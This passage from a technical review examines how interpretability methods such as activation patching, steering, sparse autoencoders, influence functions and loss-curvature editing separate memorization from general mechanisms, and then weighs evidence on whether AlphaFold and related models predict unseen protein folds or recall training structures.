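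A patch can push a model into a state that it never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose that a model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. If a patch combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. The researchers proved that something similar happens for almost any shape that the natural states form. They also found that three common intervention methods moved the activations of real networks outside their usual range.

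A patch that puts the model in an unnatural state can be harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later layers. But the unnatural state may activate a normally inactive pathway, which may produce the output the researcher predicted. The patch then appears to confirm a mechanism that the model doesn't ordinarily use. Grant and colleagues demonstrated this in small artificial examples, which gives researchers reason to check patching results but doesn't refute the published ones.

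Researchers can also wrongly conclude that an important component does nothing. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes evidence that backup components in language models can take over when a researcher disables the usual one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that interpretations of the same model could also differ depending on how the input was corrupted and how the effect was measured.

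### Steering, and the claim of a reasoning direction

Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where α sets the strength. A common choice of v is the average activation for one group of inputs minus the average for another. If adding v reliably changes the output in the expected way, the direction probably influences that behaviour. In a chemistry model, a direction for acidity would be good evidence of a general mechanism if it shifted the predictions correctly even for molecules unlike any in training. If it only made the model switch to the answer for some other stored molecule, that would suggest recall.

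Barez and colleagues point out that steering can change several properties at once, and that a direction found on one set of inputs may not work on another. Strong steering, like patching, can also take the model far outside its usual range of states.

In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used steering to study recall and reasoning in four families of language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. For each model, they averaged the activations at the end of questions that call for reasoning, such as school mathematics problems, and subtracted the average for questions that call for memory, such as naming a country's capital. For a large examination benchmark that mixes both kinds of question, they had another language model, GPT-4o, score each question from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning).

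The resulting direction separated reasoning questions from memory questions across subjects and in both English and Chinese. In one model, a question's position along it had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's scores. Steering towards the reasoning end usually improved the answers to reasoning questions, but the gains varied widely. One model went from 49.0% to 53.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Another rose from 29.2% to 44.7% on the reasoning part of the examination benchmark, and a third gained nothing on a multilingual set of mathematics problems. Steering towards the memory end usually improved the answers to memory questions.

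Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. One test used 184 questions that a model had answered wrongly and whose position along the direction disagreed with GPT-4o's score. With steering, the model answered 21% of them correctly. But accuracy started at zero and could only go up, and a random disturbance might also have corrected some of the answers.

Their most useful comparison was between GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic, which contains 5,000 variants of 100 GSM8K problems, made by changing details such as the numbers. When the researchers steered the models away from reasoning, accuracy fell more on the variants than on the originals. Mild steering even slightly improved accuracy on the originals. Both sets require the same sort of mathematics, so a difference in topic can't explain the gap. The researchers suspect that the models had seen some of the original problems in training and were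 partly answering from memory.

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) re-examined the separation in a much smaller model, with 0.6 billion weights, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of roughly similar length. A single direction classified 99.75% of them correctly, as did a probe that could use all 1,024 dimensions of the activations. But a classifier that used only which words appeared in each question, and nothing from the model, got 96% right. The direction may therefore mostly distinguish mathematics from trivia. In an earlier version of the comparison, which did not match the questions for length, length alone classified about 96.5% correctly.

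Nabi then looked at a version of the same model that had been trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. A direction newly fitted to this version still separated the questions almost perfectly, but its average similarity to the old one was 0.45, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Anyone using such a direction to detect recall would have to check it again after each round of training.

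Nabi did no steering, so these results don't contradict Hong and colleagues' steering experiments. They do weaken the inference that a direction separating two kinds of question also shows how the model is answering. The labels in both studies describe the questions, but a model can answer a mathematics problem from memory. A better test would use questions of one kind and compare those that have near copies in the training data with those that don't.

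### Sparse autoencoders

Probing and steering usually start with a property that the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for recurring patterns without being told what to find. It is a second, smaller network, trained on a large number of activations from the model under study. It learns a long list of directions $d_i$, called features, and tries to rebuild each activation from just a few of them. In the standard version, its training minimizes

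$$\Big\| h - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|,$$

where $f_i$ is how active feature i is, and the second term penalizes using many features at once. The researcher then looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name.

The name given to a feature can easily be wrong. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, which earlier studies had taken as a sign that such features represent reasoning. None passed all the tests. The researchers first took a few of the words that most activated each feature and inserted them into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For the rest, they had a language model write text that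 would activate the feature but contained no reasoning, and reword real reasoning so that the feature would stay inactive.

This doesn't show that the models can't reason. Ma and colleagues also explain mathematically why the method would tend to miss reasoning even if it were there. Words such as "wait" recur in much the same form, so a single feature can capture them. Reasoning varies from text to text and is spread over many weak directions, which the method tends to remove because it penalizes using many features.

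Even a correctly labeled feature may not reveal the mechanism. A feature in a chemistry model might respond to every carboxylic acid and to nothing else. The model could use it to work out how the acid group will behave or to narrow a search to the acids it has stored, and the feature would look the same in both cases. To find out which, a researcher could turn the feature up or down for a molecule with no close relative in the training data and see whether the prediction changes as chemistry requires.

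Features can also help show what a probe detects. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a published probe for whether statements are true to a language model instructed to answer falsely. They ranked 16,384 features by how closely they matched the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Deleting 16 features that ranked high in both changed 13% of the model's true-or-false answers, and deleting 54 changed 27%. Deleting sets of the same size that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and deleting random sets changed 1%. Some of that difference is to be expected, because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their estimated effect on the answer. But the low overlap is still a reason not to assume that the model uses whatever a probe detects.

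### Influence functions

An influence function traces an answer back to the training data. It estimates how the model's error on a question x would change if a training example z had counted for slightly more, without retraining the model. The main ingredient is the gradient, a list of how the error would respond to a small change in each weight. If $g_z$ and $g_x$ are the gradients for the training example and the question, extra weight on z lowers the error on x in proportion to

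$$g_x^{\top} H^{-1} g_z,$$

where H is a matrix that describes how sharply the training error curves as the weights change. Put simply, two examples help each other if they call for similar changes to the weights. H is far too large to compute for a big model, so researchers approximate it. Another method, TracIn, avoids H altogether. As Barez and colleagues explain, it multiplies the two gradients together at several points saved during training and adds up the results, which can also show when an example had most of its effect.

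The result is a ranking of training examples for each answer. Storing 3 + 4 in a lookup table helps with no other sum, but when a network is learning the rule for addition, each training sum should help a little with many others. A ranking dominated by a few examples that closely resemble the question therefore suggests recall, while influence spread across many examples that share only a method with the question suggests a general mechanism. Researchers have used such rankings to study where language models get their mathematical answers.

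Neither pattern is conclusive. One dominant example is also compatible with a rule, as in Feldman and Zhang's photograph study, and a broad spread could come from blending many similar cases or from hundreds of near copies. The calculation also assumes that removing an example would change the finished weights only slightly, but retraining without it could produce very different weights. Barez and colleagues consider controlled changes to the training data the strongest evidence, but these usually cost too much for models of realistic size.

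### Loss curvature

The curvature in H can help separate memorized material from shared mechanisms. A direction has high curvature if shifting the model's weights slightly along it steeply raises the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. The direction is flat if the loss hardly changes.

The loss on a single memorized example usually curves very sharply in some directions of weight space, because a small change to the weights is enough to spoil the stored answer. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, realized that when the loss is averaged over many examples, directions that matter to only one example become flatter than directions that many examples share. For instance, 1,000 memorized examples might each have a private direction with curvature 100 and all share one direction with curvature 1. The average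 curvature is then only 0.1 in each private direction, so the shared direction is ten times as curved.

To rank the directions, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens of text (words or pieces of words) through OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights and public training data. For a block of weights W, they found the main patterns $v_j$ in the activations coming in and the main patterns $u_i$ in the gradients on the output side. They then rewrote the block as a sum of simple components:

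$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad \text{curvature of component } (i,j) \approx \lambda_i \mu_j.$$

Here $\mu_j$ measures how strongly the text activates the incoming pattern, $\lambda_i$ measures how sensitive the loss is to the outgoing pattern, and $C_{ij}$ is the amount of the component in W. In three of the later layers, the researchers kept just enough of the most curved components to account for 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest.

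Given 64 tokens from one of a set of passages in its training data, the model produced the next 48 tokens exactly in 99.9% of cases before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. For famous historical quotations, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. An earlier method, which has to be trained on examples of what to forget, reduced exact recitation to 6.0% for the passages but only to 60.0% for the quotations. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

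The effect on other abilities varied widely:

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit reduced the model's accuracy less on common facts than on rare ones. Accuracy hardly changed on some of the most common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies. In one mathematics problem, the edited model wrote the same correct steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

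An experiment with images gives the clearest evidence that the edit can remove recall and leave a general mechanism in place. The researchers trained an image classifier on photographs, 10% of which had random labels. After a similar edit, the classifier gave the memorized label for 3.5% of the randomly labeled photographs, down from 81.6%. It gave the true label, which it had never seen for those photographs, for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

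The result for text may not depend on curvature. A simpler edit, which deleted the smallest components of the weights without measuring curvature, reduced recitation to 3.0% for the passages and 17.5% for the quotations. It worked less well on the images.

The loss of arithmetic is harder to interpret. The model may have memorized many small sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues accept that their method can't distinguish these. Under the formula, a component gets a low curvature if the sampled text rarely activates it, however general the rule it belongs to. Every question uses the rotation rule in a network that only adds, but an equally general rule for addition could have some of the lowest curvature in a language model that mostly processes prose. So could a rule for balancing chemical equations, unless the researchers measured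 the curvature on chemistry problems.

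## Do protein-folding models predict new folds or recall known ones?

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. There are twenty common kinds of amino acid, and biologists call each link in the chain a residue. Some stretches of the chain coil into helices, and others lie side by side and form sheets. The protein's fold is the overall three-dimensional arrangement of these pieces.

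DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) puts AlphaFold2's training set at about 132,000 structures, which laboratories had solved over several decades. Researchers have since used the model to predict hundreds of millions more. They can check only a small fraction of those by experiment, so it matters whether AlphaFold2 can predict a fold that was missing from its training data.

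### From a sequence to a structure

AlphaFold2 begins by searching databases for related proteins, mostly from other species, and aligning their sequences position by position. This multiple sequence alignment, or MSA, contains clues about which residues touch. Suppose a positively charged residue 12 attracts a negatively charged residue 47. A mutation that reverses the charge at 12 would weaken the protein unless another mutation reverses the charge at 47. Across the alignment, the two positions therefore tend to change together, which biologists call coevolution. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026) reports that about 98% of strongly coevolving pairs are close together in the folded protein. *Origins of coevolution between residues distant in protein 3D structures* (Anishchenko, 2017) found little sign of direct coupling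 between distant residues, even at sites that influence each other's function.

The network has two main modules. The Evoformer turns the alignment into a table with an entry for every pair of residues, which holds information about how far apart they are. The structure module uses this table and the protein's own sequence to place the atoms. AlphaFold2 usually feeds the table and the structure back through the network several times, a process called recycling. On the first pass, the only evidence about this particular protein is its sequence and the alignment. Later passes also use the structure from the previous pass.

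AlphaFold2 could therefore be right about a new protein because it infers from the alignment which residues touch and finds a shape that fits. That would be a general mechanism, even if it involved none of the physics of folding. It could also be right because it associates the sequence with a stored structure from the same family. Some researchers think it has also learned a rough energy function. In any case, the alignment provides much of the information needed for the prediction. As Ahdritz and colleagues point out, earlier methods predicted structures from coevolution without training on any known structures.

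Researchers score predictions in two main ways. The local distance difference test, or lDDT, takes every pair of atoms that are close together in the true structure, usually within 15 ångströms (Å, a ten-billionth of a metre). It checks how well the prediction reproduces each distance:

$$\text{lDDT} = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{t \in \{0.5,\,1,\,2,\,4\}} \left(\text{share of pairs whose distance is off by less than } t \text{ Å}\right).$$

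The TM-score lays the predicted structure over the true one and measures how far each of the L residues is from its proper place:

$$\text{TM} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \frac{1}{1 + (d_i/d_0)^2}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance for residue i, and $d_0$ is a scale that grows with the length of the protein, about 3.7 Å for 100 residues. Both scores run from 0 to 1. A TM-score above 0.5 usually means the two structures have the same fold. If a model gets both halves of a protein right but puts them together wrongly, the lDDT can stay high while the TM-score drops. AlphaFold2 also gives its own estimate of each residue's lDDT, called the pLDDT, on a scale from 0 to 100. Users commonly treat a pLDDT of 70 or more as reasonably confident.

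### Retraining without whole groups of folds

Ahdritz and colleagues showed that their open-source OpenFold was as accurate as AlphaFold2. OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy in 3% of the training time, which made it practical to retrain it many times on reduced data. They chose what to remove using CATH, a database that sorts protein structures into four classes, 42 architectures and 1,385 topologies. A topology is roughly a fold in the sense used here.

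They picked 100 topologies at random, removed every chain that contained one of them from the training data, and tested the models on one protein from each. They also trained models on smaller and smaller shares of the remaining topologies. The model trained on only 5% of them, or about 2,000 chains, still reached an lDDT of nearly 0.6 on the 100 held-out topologies. The first AlphaFold, trained on over 100,000 chains, did about as well in a 2018 competition.

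The researchers also tested the models on CAMEO, a separate set of recently solved proteins, so that they could compare all of them on the same questions:

| Training data | Mean lDDT on CAMEO |
|---|---|
| All topologies except the 100 held out | 0.806 |
| 50% of those topologies | 0.786 |
| 10% | 0.678 |
| 5% | 0.567 |
| Proteins made mainly of helices | 0.689 |
| Proteins made mainly of sheets | 0.713 |

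These training runs were short, and a fully trained OpenFold scores about 0.90 on the same set. Many CAMEO proteins probably still had a relative with the same fold in the reduced training data, so the 100 held-out topologies are a better test of new folds. Even so, a network that recalled whole folds should have lost much more than 0.02 when half the topologies were removed.

The variety of folds in the training data still mattered. A model trained on 6,400 chains from 10% of the topologies did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains picked at random from the full dataset. A structure with an lDDT of 0.6 is also too rough for a chemist to use to design a drug.

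The last two rows of the table come from a harsher experiment, in which the researchers trained one model almost entirely on helices and another almost entirely on sheets. Both scored above 0.7 on proteins that contain substantial amounts of both structures. Neither training set was completely pure, since proteins made mainly of helices can include a little sheet, and proteins made mainly of sheets can include a little helix. On one protein made almost entirely of sheets, the helix-trained model failed to form proper sheets and put a small helix where none belonged. On another protein, it gave the sheet regions roughly the right shape but placed the atoms too imprecisely for those regions to count as sheets.

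Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the network learns local patterns, such as how a short stretch of alignment corresponds to a short stretch of structure, and doesn't depend much on having stored the overall fold. Their training records support this, since OpenFold learned to predict fragments of ten residues well before it could predict whole proteins. The experiment is good evidence that AlphaFold2's architecture can assemble known pieces into a fold that was not in its training data. It is weaker evidence about proteins with few known relatives, because the models were given alignments. Ahdritz and colleagues say that AlphaFold2 learns how alignments relate to structures, and that nobody has shown it would work on problems without coevolution.

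### New natural proteins, orphans and designs

In the CASP competition, researchers predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. The finished OpenFold did as well as AlphaFold2 on proteins from CASP15, the 2022 round. But new structures often have familiar folds, so this is not a clean test of whether the models can predict new folds. Ahdritz and colleagues judge that AlphaFold2 has arguably solved structure prediction for natural proteins with enough related sequences in the alignment.

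That judgement concerns single structures, but many proteins have more than one. In *Structure prediction of alternative protein conformations*, Bryant and Noé (2024) created CFold by retraining AlphaFold2's network with only one shape of each such protein in the training data. According to Lee and Porter, CFold correctly predicted 57% of the shapes missing from its training. Most of these successes involved small or moderate changes, such as one part of a protein swinging relative to another, which leave the pattern of contacts much the same. CFold did badly on larger changes. AI models also missed important changes of shape in CASP16, the 2024 round.

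Lee and Porter describe two natural proteins whose structures resemble nothing in the training data. One is pro-interleukin-18, the precursor of the immune protein interleukin-18. The structure of interleukin-18 was in the training data, and both AlphaFold2 and its successor AlphaFold 3 predict that the precursor has the same structure, but experiments show that the two differ substantially. The other is the eye-lens protein MP20. Copies of MP20 stack on top of one another, but AlphaFold tends to predict a side-by-side arrangement like those already known. Lee and Porter tried every AlphaFold-based sampling method they had on both proteins, and none gave the right answer. Two failures are too few to show how often this happens, but in both cases the wrong answer was one that recall would produce.

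Orphan proteins have few or no known relatives, so the alignment contributes little. *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) notes that predictors built on protein language models tend to beat AlphaFold2 on these proteins. Such language models learn evolutionary patterns by filling in missing residues in millions of sequences. The paper's model, also called SimpleFold, uses one of them and needs no alignment. But it isn't an independent test of whether folding can be learned from scratch, because its largest version trained on about nine million structures, most of them predicted by earlier AI models.

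Gut, Kleinschmidt and Lemmin (2026), in *Synthetic sequence alignments as programmable probes of learned conformational landscapes*, found that AlphaFold2 without any alignment remained fairly accurate on 12 small proteins that fold very quickly, but was considerably less accurate on 30 longer and more varied ones. The small proteins may have sequences that make their folds easy to work out. AlphaFold2 may also have recalled their structures, which were probably in the training data because folding researchers study these proteins often. This experiment can't separate the two explanations.

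Although evolution never produced designed proteins, many are a weaker test than they appear, because they start from a natural backbone and a database search with their sequences can still find natural relatives. *Limitations of the refolding pipeline for de novo protein design* (2026) describes sequences that a design program generated for natural structures. Only about 41% of their residues matched the originals, yet even after further mutations their alignments were nearly as deep as those of natural proteins.

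### Proteins with two folds

Fold-switching proteins provide a sharper test. Each has a single sequence that takes two distinct folds, often depending on what it binds, and the two folds can have quite different contacts. Lee and Porter estimate that perhaps 4–5% of proteins switch folds. A model that had learned how proteins fold should predict both folds, at least when the alignment contains evidence for both.

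Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested several versions of AlphaFold on 92 fold-switching proteins. AlphaFold2's training data probably included both folds of every protein. With standard settings it found both folds for 11 proteins, and AlphaFold 3 found both for 7. The best special sampling method found both for 18. All the methods together produced more than 280,000 structures and found both folds for 32 of the 92 proteins, or 35%.

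This rate is low partly because AlphaFold2 failed to use evidence in the alignment. An earlier analysis had found coevolutionary evidence for both folds in 56 of the proteins, but AlphaFold2 missed one of the folds in 35 of them.

The researchers then tried seven proteins for which the relevant structure was not in the training data. In about 280,000 more attempts, AlphaFold succeeded on one. The drop from 32 of 92 to 1 of 7 is weak evidence of recall because the second sample is so small. A method with a true success rate of 35% would get at most one of seven about a quarter of the time. Five of the seven were also relatives of a single protein, RfaH, so the tests were not really independent. Which protein succeeded is more suggestive of recall. It was the relative whose switching region most resembled that of RfaH from the bacterium *E. coli*, which AlphaFold had probably trained on.

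The other two proteins were Sa1 and BCCIPα. Sa1 is a designed protein that switches between two folds with temperature, and nearly 99% of the predictions gave the same fold. Another sampling method later produced the missing fold. Chakravarty and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which probably included a related protein with that fold.

The human proteins BCCIPα and BCCIPβ have sequences that are 80% identical, but laboratories have found completely different structures for them. AlphaFold never produced the laboratory structure for BCCIPα, and 54% of its 3,755 predictions gave it the structure of BCCIPβ. Proteins with 80% identical sequences almost always have the same fold, so AlphaFold may have applied a good general rule to an exception. It is also not certain that AlphaFold was wrong, because the laboratory structure shows BCCIPα attached to another protein, and BCCIPα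 might look like BCCIPβ when it is free. However, adding the partner protein to the input didn't change AlphaFold's prediction.

### The RfaH experiment

RfaH is a protein that helps bacteria switch on certain genes. One end of it, the C-terminal domain, is a bundle of helices while it is packed against the rest of the protein. When RfaH binds to a particular stretch of DNA and to the enzyme that copies genes, this domain comes loose and refolds into sheets. The domain also forms sheets when laboratories make it by itself.

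Chakravarty and colleagues first gave the whole protein and its alignment to ColabFold, a faster version of AlphaFold2. ColabFold predicted sheets for the domain on the first pass, but the prediction gradually changed to helices with more recycling. ColabFold draws a new sample of the alignment at each pass, which might have explained the change, so they ran each sample separately with no recycling. Every run produced sheets. The alignment therefore favoured sheets, and something else in the network shifted the prediction towards helices.

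Chakravarty and colleagues then gave ColabFold the sequence of the C-terminal domain alone, with no related sequences and no recycling. A single sequence provides no coevolutionary information. All 25 predicted models were bundles of helices, although the isolated domain forms sheets. The researchers conclude that AlphaFold2 probably memorized the helical form during training.

A later result weakens this last step. Lee and Porter report that CFold also predicts a bundle of helices from the domain's sequence alone, even though the helical form of RfaH was not in its training data. Some amino acids are much more common in helices than in sheets, so CFold may be using that as a heuristic, and AlphaFold2 may be doing the same. The 25 helical models are good evidence that the network had not learned the physics of this domain, but on their own they don't show that it recalled RfaH.

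The two networks differ more clearly on the whole protein. Given the full alignment, AlphaFold2 confidently and accurately predicts the form with the helices, whereas CFold predicts only the form with the sheets. Chakravarty and colleagues found a similar hint in XCL1, an immune protein that can pair with a copy of itself in a different fold. No version of AlphaFold predicted the paired form from an alignment, but AlphaFold2 predicted it from the sequence alone, with no recycling.

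### The dispute over AF-Cluster

AF-Cluster, the method that found 18 fold switchers, was the subject of a long argument. In *Predicting multiple conformations via sequence clustering and AlphaFold2*, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) grouped similar sequences in an alignment into clusters and ran AlphaFold2 on each cluster. For several fold switchers, AlphaFold2 predicted different folds from different clusters with high confidence. The researchers proposed that an alignment can mix the coevolutionary signals of two folds and that clustering separates them. To check this, they gave clusters for one fold switcher, KaiB, to a model trained on alignments but not structures. The contacts it predicted from these clusters matched one of KaiB's folds better than those it predicted from random samples of the alignment.

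Critics replied that the clusters might be unnecessary. *ColabFold predicts alternative protein structures from single sequences, coevolution unnecessary for AF-cluster* reports predictions from single sequences that were very close to AF-Cluster's. The average difference was within 2.0 Å for relatives of KaiB and 1.8 Å for the switching domain of RfaH, but a much larger 5.2 Å for a third protein, Mad2. If one sequence gives almost the same answer as a cluster of ten, coevolution within the cluster can't have produced that answer.

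Wayment-Steele and three colleagues answered in 2025 with *Does Sequence Clustering Confound AlphaFold2?* As Lee and Porter summarize it, the team found 12 of 345 clusters from which AlphaFold2 predicted a correct fold of RfaH or Mad2 at least half the time. They then shuffled the columns of those clusters' alignments, which, as *AlphaInterp* explains, destroys the correlations between positions but keeps the mix of amino acids at each position. AlphaFold2 then found the correct folds less often, so its predictions had depended partly on the correlations.

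Lee and Porter say this doesn't address the relevant question, which is whether AlphaFold2 could have predicted these folds without training on them. They gave the same 12 clusters to CFold and generated 100 structures from each, but none of the 1,200 structures matched experiment.

These findings are compatible, because coevolution in a small cluster may help AlphaFold2 arrive at one stored structure instead of another without containing enough information to build that structure from nothing. Column shuffling tests whether the signal affects AlphaFold2's predictions, and CFold tests whether the signal is enough without the stored structure. Other groups have also found that selecting sequences can help AlphaFold2 reach a second fold. *Leveraging Sequence Purification for Accurate Prediction of Multiple Conformational States with AlphaFold2* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly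 filtered alignments for sequences that favoured one shape, and *SF-Cluster* (2026) chose sequences by how strained their local interactions were likely to be. Both used AlphaFold2 with its usual training, so their successes can't show whether the second folds came from the alignment or from memory.

### Leaving the second fold out of training

Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, used CFold for a more systematic test. They chose eight fold switchers and looked for the second fold of each, the one CFold tends to miss. Seven of these second folds were absent from CFold's training data. AlphaFold2 probably trained on those seven, and it can predict six of them.

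CFold predicted none of the seven second folds from full alignments or random samples of them. Sorting the sequences with AF-Cluster's method didn't help. Another way of selecting related sequences produced one good prediction, for a version of KaiB, where "good" meant a TM-score of at least 0.6. That prediction would have failed the stricter threshold of 0.8 that Bryant and Noé used. The only second fold that CFold predicted from a full alignment was the one in its training data.

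CFold also predicted the first fold of all eight proteins, and all of those folds were in its training data. This result adds little evidence, because Schafer and Porter defined the first fold as the one CFold predicts most confidently from a large alignment. The useful comparison is between AlphaFold2, which got six out of seven, and CFold, which has the same architecture but got one out of seven. Three of the seven were versions of KaiB, so they are not all independent cases.

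CFold also trained on fewer structures, a little over 50,000, so it might have missed some general principle. Schafer and Porter think this unlikely, because OpenFold did nearly as well with 10,000 chains as with the full set. But that result was an average over ordinary proteins. Ahdritz and colleagues warn that their briefly trained models had not learned rarer kinds of local structure. An unusual second fold may well need more data than an ordinary one. As Schafer and Porter say, the best test would be to retrain AlphaFold2 on everything except the second folds, but that would take a great deal of computing.

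Most of the evidence for recall in fold switchers comes from Porter's group. Gut and colleagues, who work independently of that group, tested the same proteins with artificial alignments. For each known fold, they used a design program to generate 128 sequences that should take that shape, and gave the predictors these sequences as the alignment. The predictors produced 150 of 174 folds. Only 3% of the artificial sequences were at least half identical to a sequence in the main protein database, and removing those had little effect. So the network can use an alignment of sequences that are new to it, provided that the alignment clearly indicates one fold.

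This looks more like a general mechanism, but recall is still possible because most of the 174 folds were probably in the training data. Four proteins with structures solved after AlphaFold2's training cutoff gave similar results, but Gut and colleagues acknowledge that related structures might have been available. The method also requires knowing the target fold in advance, because the artificial sequences come from it. Without that knowledge, a user has only the natural alignment, from which AlphaFold often fails to find a second fold.

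### Confidence scores on unfamiliar folds

A wrong prediction does less harm if the model marks it as doubtful. AlphaFold2's confidence score, pLDDT, flags wrong predictions well on ordinary proteins. On fold switchers, Chakravarty and colleagues found that it often scored wrong structures higher than correct ones. About 30% of all AF-Cluster's predictions matched neither of a protein's real folds, compared with nearly 70% of its top-ranked predictions. AF-Cluster found the less common fold for 18 proteins, but only 7 of these remained when the researchers kept just the high-quality predictions. A user who followed the usual advice to discard low-confidence structures would therefore have lost many correct ones.

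For the engineered protein GB98-T25I, CFold also gave higher confidence to a structure that nobody has observed (0.82) than to the real helical fold (0.70). Gut and colleagues gave AlphaFold2 the sequence of one protein with an artificial alignment for a completely different fold. AlphaFold2 predicted the wrong fold for about half of the 30 varied proteins, while the pLDDT stayed high, but it did not do so for most of the small, fast-folding proteins. High confidence in such cases seems to mean that the predicted structure fits the network's inputs, which may themselves be misleading.

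In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) asked whether confidence also depends on familiarity. (This is a different Feldman from the one who defined memorization.) For each of 200 recent proteins, they searched the structures available before AlphaFold 3's training cutoff for the closest match in shape. Among single-chain proteins, AlphaFold 3 was more confident when the match was better, with a correlation of 0.39. Sequence similarity had almost no effect on its confidence.

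The researchers take this as a sign that confidence reflects the availability of a similar training structure more than the quality of the prediction. Their figures don't support that comparison, because for single-chain proteins without close relatives by sequence, confidence correlated less with the quality of the best match (0.51) than with actual accuracy (0.59). The network may simply be more accurate, and rightly more confident, when it has trained on something similar. The researchers also found that AlphaFold 3 picked the best of its own five predictions only about 25% of the time, hardly better than chance. But the five predictions are usually so alike that a wrong choice lowered the TM-score by only about 0.01 on average, though sometimes by as much as 0.17.

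### When should a mutation change the prediction?

The same researchers ran a perturbation test on AlphaFold 3 with 200 proteins. Half of the proteins shared at least 30% of their sequence with a protein in the older data, and half did not. The researchers replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and then 70% of each protein's residues. They chose replacements likely to do the most damage, such as a large water-loving residue in place of a small oily one, and concentrated them near the middle of the sequence, which is more likely to be buried in the protein's core. They then compared each new prediction with the one for the original sequence.

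The predicted fold of single-chain proteins stayed the same on average even with 40% of the residues replaced. Deleting up to 10% of the residues also left most of these predicted folds intact. Predictions for complexes of several chains changed after fewer mutations. In 15 known fold switchers, the mutations targeted regions known to affect switching, yet AlphaFold 3's predictions changed little when less than 40% of the residues were replaced.

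An unchanged prediction is a sign of recall only if the mutations would have changed the real protein's structure. Natural relatives often keep the same fold even when most of their residues differ. Bryant and Noé, for example, grouped proteins that shared as little as 30% of their sequence, so that similar structures would end up together. A protein with 40% of its residues replaced still shares 60% with the original. For a natural relative that similar, the same fold would be the right prediction.

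Feldman and colleagues reply that their mutants are unlike natural relatives. Evolution removes changes that ruin a protein, and a harmful mutation often survives only alongside another that compensates for it. Their mutations were meant to be harmful, with no others to compensate. This is a good reason to think that many of the heavily mutated proteins would not fold, but nobody made them to check. Nobody made the mutated fold switchers either, and a change in a region that controls switching does not necessarily trigger the switch.

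It also isn't obvious what AlphaFold 3 should predict for a mutated protein that would not fold at all. The program always produces a structure, so users have to rely on its confidence score for a warning. The average score fell from 0.73 with 5% of residues replaced to 0.62 with 20%, and dropped below the usual cutoff of 0.6 at 40%. A user would have had some warning about the most heavily mutated proteins, but probably too little about those with 20% replaced.

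The experiment is also stronger evidence that AlphaFold 3 is insensitive to the mutations than that it recalls known folds. If the model were matching each sequence to a close relative in its training data, proteins without such relatives should have behaved differently, and they didn't. They could still have resembled a training protein in shape, however. Feldman and colleagues mention another explanation, which is that the alignment hides the mutations. A search with the mutated sequence can still find the protein's natural relatives, which all indicate the original fold.

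Two other results support this. ESMFold, which uses a language model instead of an alignment, changed its predictions sharply as the share of replaced residues rose from 20% to 40%. And *Limitations of the refolding pipeline* found that AlphaFold2 with an alignment could barely tell mutated sequences from intact ones. Without an alignment, it did respond to mutations in the redesigned proteins. Nearly 60% of these passed a standard computer check for a good design when 10% of residues were mutated, but only 20% passed when twice as many were. AlphaFold's insensitivity to mutations may therefore come more from its heavy reliance on the alignment than from stored structures.

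Well-chosen mutations can have the opposite effect. *AF2-Mutation* (2023) describes a program that searched for up to three residue changes that would alter AlphaFold2's prediction as much as possible, and some of them changed it significantly. *On the Robustness of AlphaFold* (2023) describes a similar test on 111 proteins related to COVID-19, in which changing five residues produced very different predicted structures with about the same confidence as the originals. These predictions are probably wrong, because so few changes rarely give a protein a new fold, but again nobody checked in a laboratory. So AlphaFold's predictions seem to change too little in response to some mutations and too much in response to others.

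Engineered proteins with known structures make a fairer test. GB98-T25I switches between a bundle of three helices and a fold that combines a helix with sheets. GB98, which differs from it by one residue, is not known to switch, and neither is a third protein produced by another single change. Schafer and Porter found that CFold predicted both folds for all three, so its predictions did not reflect the changes that matter. It did better when the sequences were less alike, correctly predicting no second fold for NusG, a relative of RfaH with only one known fold.

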